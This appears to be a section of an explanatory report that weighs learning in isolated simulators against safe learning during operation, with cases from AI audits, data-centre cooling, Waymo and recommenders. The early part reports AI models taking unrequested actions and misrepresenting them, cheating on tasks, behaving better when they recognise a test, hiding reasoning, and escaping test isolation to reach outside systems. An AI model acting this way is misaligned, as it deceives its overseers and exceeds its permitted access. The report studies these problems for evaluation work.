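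Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases according to this automatic evaluator. When people reviewed the failures, they judged that 68.8% could happen in reality. If the same share applied to the safest agent, its rate of realistic failures would be about 16%. The cases were chosen to be risky, so neither figure predicts how often the agent would fail in ordinary work. ToolEmu remains in use, and *LCO* tested its safety method with it in 2026.

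Anthropic's Petri, first released in October 2025, also simulates the user and conducts conversations of many turns. An audit works like this:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to test. In one, the model under test receives private information that could clear somebody of blame.
2. A language model called the auditor invents the details, plays the user and supplies the tools' replies.
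3. The model under test responds, and the auditor adapts its next message.
4. One or more judge models read the transcript and score it for behaviors such as deception or cooperation with misuse.

The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Petri found deception and whistleblowing in a first test of 14 models. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 seed instructions on every model, and three judges scored each of the 362 transcripts per model. Newer models mostly behaved better than their predecessors. Grok 4 stood out for repeatedly taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when the user asked.

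Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute numbers depend on how many seed instructions encourage the behavior. The near-collision rate in adaptive stress testing had the same limitation.

Mistaken verdicts are also harder to identify in text than in a collision test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes runs of an Anthropic model that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. These verdicts looked like false alarms at first because the model's account of its work seemed honest, but the numbers in it differed from those in the model's code. A reviewer who relied on the account would have dismissed a correct alarm.

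### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a robot in a simulator, a language model can detect signs that a situation is artificial and act differently because of them. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it creates another sim-to-real gap. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, engineers will measure a failure rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate in use.

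SPiDR's bound on harm during real operation helps little if a model changes its behavior because of one suspicious detail. Such a model is extremely sensitive to its state, so even a very accurate copy would give a weak bound.

To make Petri's conversations more believable, Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions with more background detail and used a classifier to send implausible auditor messages back for rewriting before they reached the model under test. Together, these changes reduced test recognition by a median of 47.3% on Claude models, counting only cases where the recognition appeared in the model's reasoning. Some clues, such as unusual authority or conflicting goals, have to stay because they are part of the test.

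When the scenarios were made more realistic, several models took less unrequested initiative. The transcripts suggested that some models had missed or ignored the planted temptations, which now came later and among more routine material, so the drop may not mean that the models' behavior had improved.

*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and that a nonprofit now develops it. Petri 3.0, released in May 2026, changed the test setting as well as the script. An add-on described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* runs the model in the scaffold it would have in real use, with the real standing instructions and tool definitions.

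In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) scored how hard it was to distinguish audits from real use. Giving the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code raised the average score from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models' rate of cheating on tasks did not change significantly, which suggests that recognizing an audit had little effect on cheating in the models they tested.

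That result may not hold for newer models. In November 2026, peralice took a task on which Anthropic's models tended to cheat and added a sentence telling them it was part of a benchmark. With the sentence, Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell from 57% of runs to 53%, and that of its successor, Fable 5.2, fell from 34% to 7%. The evidence is tentative because the experiment used a single task and told the models something they would normally have to infer. Still, Fable 5.2 cheated less when told it was being tested, and this kind of change would make tests understate cheating.

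Laboratories have begun to report how often a model's recognition that it is being tested affects their own tests. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity and had a judge score each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports from the model's system card (the safety report published with it) that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives almost no indication of how these choices changed, so readers can't tell how much to adjust the audit results.

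OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, limits what can be concluded from such results. According to Transformer, Astra mentioned being tested much more often in its written reasoning than Sol did. The independent evaluator Apollo Research concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its own tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way. Astra may also recognize tests without mentioning them in its written reasoning, since OpenAI found that it has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information.

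A failure found in such a test is still informative, because the model misbehaved even though it may have suspected it was being tested. A result with no failures is much harder to interpret. Engineers can compare results with and without clues that reveal the test, as peralice did, but this measures only the effect of the clues they know about.

### When the isolation fails

A language-model agent can get out of its test environment in a way that a simulated warehouse robot cannot, because the agent's commands work on any computer it can reach, while the robot's steering commands work only in its simulator. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test got past their isolation and reached another company's systems.

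Failure search in isolation is therefore harmless only while the isolation holds. The risk is greatest in the most ambitious searches, because engineers deliberately provoke dangerous behavior and sometimes measure the skills that could help a model escape a sandbox. Operators should estimate the expected harm as the probability of an escape multiplied by the harm it could do, rather than assume it is zero. If each test run has a one in a million chance of escaping, a search of 100,000 independent runs has a nearly 10% chance of at least one escape.

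After the incident, OpenAI introduced stricter controls on training and evaluations. For Astra and similar models, it also isolates the systems more strictly, monitors all tool use and alerts people who can stop a run. A new model must pass an alignment evaluation before employees may use it. The isolated copy now has the kind of behavioral limits that safe exploration places on a deployed system. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

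For software agents, realism can conflict with isolation in a way that it does not for robots. A more accurate model of the warehouse floor makes a robot simulator no more dangerous, but a live network connection that makes a sandbox more realistic also gives the agent a way out. ToolEmu does not execute anything the agent writes, so the agent cannot escape that way, but the emulator may produce replies that no real tool would give. Copies of real instructions and code, like those Kissane and colleagues used, can make a test more believable without connecting it to anything outside.

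## When does each strategy suit?

Most projects use both strategies, so engineers mainly decide how much a system should learn in isolation and how much during operation. Seven conditions affect that decision.

| Condition | Favours safe exploration | Favours an isolated copy | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fidelity of the simulator | Low | High | The copy also learns whatever the simulator gets wrong |
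| Severity and reversibility of one failure | Mild and reversible | Severe or permanent | Learning in operation usually involves some real failures |
| Prior knowledge of the hazards | Engineers can name and measure them | Engineers still have to find them | Shields and cost budgets need a definition of harm |
| Pace of change in the environment | Fast | Slow | A simulator goes out of date |
| Length of deployment | Long | Short | The failures of the learning phase happen once, while a higher failure rate adds harm at every later step |
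| Strength of the isolation | Weak | Strong | The copy's failures are harmless only if they stay inside |
| Cost of human supervision | Low, with time to react | High, or people react too slowly | Somebody has to watch a system that learns at work |

A weakly isolated copy loses its main advantage, as OpenAI found when its models escaped from a test in July 2026, and then needs limits of its own. This is not really a reason to learn in the real world instead.

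Neither strategy suits when the simulator is poor and nobody knows the hazards, because a search in the copy will give misleading results and a shield will block the wrong actions. The operator then has to start with a very narrow operating range, keep people in control, and use measurements from that operation to improve either the simulator or the shield's limits.

### A break-even calculation

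The length of deployment affects which strategy suits, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. One warehouse robot learns on the real floor under constraints, and another starts work with a fixed policy learned in a simulator.

| | Constrained learning | Policy trained in isolation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real failures while learning | 100,000 steps × 0.001 = 100 | 0 |
| Failures in the next million steps | 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100 | 1,000,000 × 0.0005 = 500 |
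| Total | 200 | 500 |

The isolated policy fails five times as often once deployed because the simulator differs from the real floor. The strategies break even when its deployed failure rate is

0.0001 + 0.001 × (100,000/1,000,000) = 0.0002.

The second term spreads the failures of the learning phase over the later steps, so it shrinks as the deployment gets longer. Over ten million steps, the isolated policy would need a failure rate of 0.00011 to break even. Over a short deployment, it can break even with a much higher rate. At its actual rate of 0.0005, both strategies reach 125 failures after 250,000 steps, which is about seven hours of driving at ten steps a second.

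A robot that keeps learning can adapt to a new layout, as noted in the table, but if the layout changes so much every 250,000 steps that the robot has to start again, it loses its advantage over the isolated policy.

Engineers don't know in advance what the isolated policy's fault rate will be once it is deployed. By the 3/n rule, they would need 15,000 faultless steps on the real floor to show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 0.0002 per step. Steps within a trip are not independent, so they would need more.

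### When one failure outweighs the rest

The calculation counts a scraped box and a crushed foot equally. Suppose that 1% of the failures during constrained learning seriously injure someone, because the robot is trying unfamiliar movements, and that the share after learning is 0.1% for both robots. Constrained learning then causes 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 serious injuries on average, more than twice the isolated policy's 0.5, despite having fewer than half as many failures. If a single serious injury would end the project, the chance of it ending is about 67% with constrained learning and 39% with the isolated policy.

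Constrained learning would have to keep the share of serious failures during training below 0.4% to cause fewer injuries than the isolated policy. A low speed limit might achieve this, since it makes collisions rarer and milder.

The comparison could reverse if the simulator had no wet floors, because the isolated policy might then slide into people at full speed. If 1% of its 500 failures were serious, it would injure five people. Engineers therefore need to estimate severity separately for each phase, but they have the least data on the rarest and worst failures.

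### Industrial cooling

Data centres suit learning in operation because sensors measure the temperatures that matter, operators are on duty, and conventional control rules can take over at any time. In 2018, Google let an AI system directly control the cooling in several of its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the system read thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the system picked the actions that used the least energy within its safety constraints.

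Eight mechanisms limited the risk. The system discarded actions when it had low confidence in its predictions. It checked the rest against the operators' list of constraints, and the data centre's local controller checked them again. If the system broke a constraint, control passed smoothly to a neutral state, and an operator could take over when necessary.

The engineers began with a narrow operating range, which gave up some energy savings, and planned to widen it later. Efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later, while training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. The system also learned to use cold winter weather to produce colder water than normal.

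The effort of supervision influenced the design. An earlier version had only made recommendations, which operators complained took too much effort to carry out. Direct control took less effort to supervise, but only because the automatic checks did much of what the operators had done.

The Google case is better evidence for limited learning during operation than for RL. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed RL, because the published descriptions also fit a controller that predicts outcomes and then optimises. It instead counts a later project in which Luo and colleagues tested an RL agent on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings. They trained the agent offline because exploring in a live building is expensive and unsafe. The agent could guarantee that its own actions stayed within limits, such as the range of a set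 point, but it relied on predictions to keep future sensor readings within limits.

More recent work has also moved the learning away from live equipment. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues, which reported energy savings of 14–21% from offline RL in a production data centre. Offline RL fits neither column of the table, but it suits cooling because data centres record years of sensor readings it can learn from.

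For liquid-cooled supercomputers, *LC-Opt* (2025) proposes deploying the agent in stages. The agent trains in a simulator, where engineers also develop its guardrails. After hardware tests, it runs in "shadow mode", where it receives live sensor data and makes decisions that the software only logs and compares with the existing controller's. It then takes control in phases. Shadow mode carries no risk, but engineers can't use it to learn how the plant would have responded to a decision the existing controller didn't make. They can learn that only when the agent takes control, so the guardrails still matter at that stage.

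Evidence from such deployments is thin. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, concludes that this evidence has not kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms. The evidence from cooling therefore shows that both strategies can save energy, but not which one causes fewer failures.

### Automated driving

For automated driving, the conditions in the table conflict. A single failure can kill someone, which favours isolation. But roads and traffic keep changing, and a fleet may operate for years, which favours learning from operation. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) therefore uses both. Its software has driven billions of miles in virtual worlds and, by February 2026, nearly 200 million miles on real roads without a human driver. Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) that the company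 expands to new places through trials on closed courses, followed by phased tests on public roads.

Waymo learns from failures in operation and limits where its cars may drive in the meantime. This is not safe exploration in the strict sense, because the company changes the cars' behaviour through software releases, and the cars don't try risky manoeuvres to learn.

A fault with school buses shows how this works. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's filing with the federal road-safety regulator, gives this chronology:

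1. In mid-September 2025, Waymo widely deployed a release that changed how its software predicted what other road users would do. The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could conclude that it was in the way and drive on.
2. On 22 September, field monitoring recorded the first known case. A car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm.
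3. In October, engineers noticed that such events had become more frequent, found the cause and wrote a fix.
4. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed the fix in stages, outside its normal release schedule. In December it issued a formal recall that covered 3,067 vehicles.

There were no collisions, but police or other authorities issued 12 citations. Every car had the fix eight weeks after the first known case. Neither the old feature nor the new prediction method caused the fault alone, so separate tests of each could easily have missed it.

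Whether the fix solved the whole problem is still in dispute. In a letter published by NHTSA, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, though some of those may have involved cars that had not yet received the fix. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, which has not reached a finding. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

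At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children, and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from federal accident investigators, also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus. Human supervision was available and quick, but it turned a correct decision into a violation. The drawbacks of supervision therefore include the supervisors' mistakes.

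Problems in freeway construction zones have been harder to fix. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company paused freeway driving in several cities in May to improve how its cars respond. On 11 November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars entered an active construction zone. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the state's finding that this happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles safely before they may return. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*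 (2026) reports two further recalls later that month.

These cases support the combination of strategies the table suggests for driving, but also show that learning from operation works only if the operator recognises the whole class of failure. A fix for one kind of closed lane may leave the cars unprepared for another. Until engineers have a fix they can trust, narrowing the operating range is more dependable.

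### Recommender systems

Exploration during operation suits systems that are hard to simulate accurately, change constantly and have mild failures. For example, a music service that adds new songs every day has no record of how listeners react to them, and a simulator would need a model of the very preferences the service wants to discover. A poor recommendation usually does little harm, because the user can skip it.

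*Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method of this kind, called DEPSUE. Safety here means that average performance, such as the share of recommended songs that users play, stays above a threshold, set in the experiments at 95% of the old policy's performance.

Before the first deployment, the method estimates from the logs a value that the new policy's performance will exceed with high probability. It accepts the policy only if this cautious estimate is above C. Used alone, this test is so strict that the policy hardly ever recommends anything new, because the logs contain no evidence in favour of new items. DEPSUE therefore relaxes the limit over several deployments. For deployment k it requires

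cautious estimate for policy k + measured performance of policies 1 to k − 1 > k·C.

Suppose the old policy's performance is 1, so C = 0.95, and the first new policy achieves 1.05. The second then needs a cautious estimate of only 2 × 0.95 − 1.05 = 0.85. The first policy's good results allow riskier recommendations in the second, as unused budget does in SOOPER.

In one experiment, Kiyohara and colleagues turned a collection of labelled Wikipedia documents into a recommendation problem, treating the documents as users and the labels as items. They repeated the experiment 30 times with each of three old policies.

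| Quality of the old policy | New items recommended, one deployment | New items recommended, five deployments | Runs below the limit, five deployments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor | 9.1% | 10.8% | 0 of 30 |
| Medium | 3.2% | 6.7% | 0 of 30 |
| Near-optimal | 1.1% | 2.4% | 2 of 30 |

Two standard methods that learned from the logs without a safety limit fell below the threshold in every run. Relaxing the limit in stages allowed more exploration in all three cases, but the benefit depended on the old policy. A much simpler method, which keeps the old policy and recommends a random new item 5% of the time, never fell below the threshold. With the near-optimal old policy, it also recommended twice as many new items as DEPSUE over five deployments and performed slightly better.

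The experiments involved no live users, so they test the algorithm but not whether real users will tolerate the exploration. Like a CMDP budget, the threshold limits only an average, so it is better suited to the risk of recommending dull songs than to the risk of recommending harmful videos. For harmful content, the severity condition applies again, and the service would need to screen new items before anyone sees them.

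### Could better simulators replace most real-world learning?

The case for simulators has become stronger since Ray and colleagues predicted in 2019 that RL would shift towards training in the real world. Waymo argues that a fleet can't learn enough from events it almost never meets. Most driving simulators learn only from a company's own road data, so they lack the same rare events. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo introduced in February 2026, builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned to generate interactive environments from a large and varied set of videos. The Waymo model can therefore produce scenes that no Waymo car has recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road, as both camera images and lidar, the laser measurements used to judge distance.

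In an isolated copy, engineers can also change one thing at a time, such as adding a road user or covering a dry street with snow. They can replay a recorded drive with a different decision to see whether a car that gave way could safely have gone ahead. Real operation never provides that comparison, because the car can take only one of the two actions.

Waymo has driven for years with many versions of its software, but in February its total was still below the 275 million miles without a death in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Careful real-world learning is too slow for the rarest dangers, and Feng and colleagues' accelerated vehicle tests show how much time simulated traffic can save.

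The strongest argument on the other side is that engineers have no recordings of their own to check such a simulator against when it shows an event the fleet has never met. They can compare a simulated left turn with thousands of recorded ones, but for a new event, a convincing picture is weak evidence that the water, the animal or the other drivers would behave that way. The model error in SPiDR's bound is unknown for the same reason.

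A car can mishandle a hazard that its developer is able to simulate. Waymo's published examples of simulated scenes include a residential street under standing water. Two months later, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit, slowed down, but continued into water too deep to cross. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo restricted its cars the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. The final software remedy was still in development when the company filed the report in May. The report gives no cause, so the incident doesn't prove that the simulator was inaccurate. Engineers may never have tested this situation, or may have tested it too late.

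If a simulator can reproduce a failure once engineers know about it, a better search could have found it before release. This is probably true of the school-bus fault, because it arose inside Waymo's own software and a simulated bus that stayed long enough might have triggered it. Better simulators and more thorough searches should reduce such failures. But engineers could have learned only from real people about failures that the simulator can't reproduce even afterwards, which may include an assistant's wrong answer or a listener's reaction to a new song.

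Simulators can also do more to find failures than to measure how often they happen, because measuring rates still requires real data, such as how often roads flood. An operator could test how far to trust a simulator by recording the share of failures in operation that it reproduces. If that share is high and rising, the operator has reason to move more of the learning into isolated copies.
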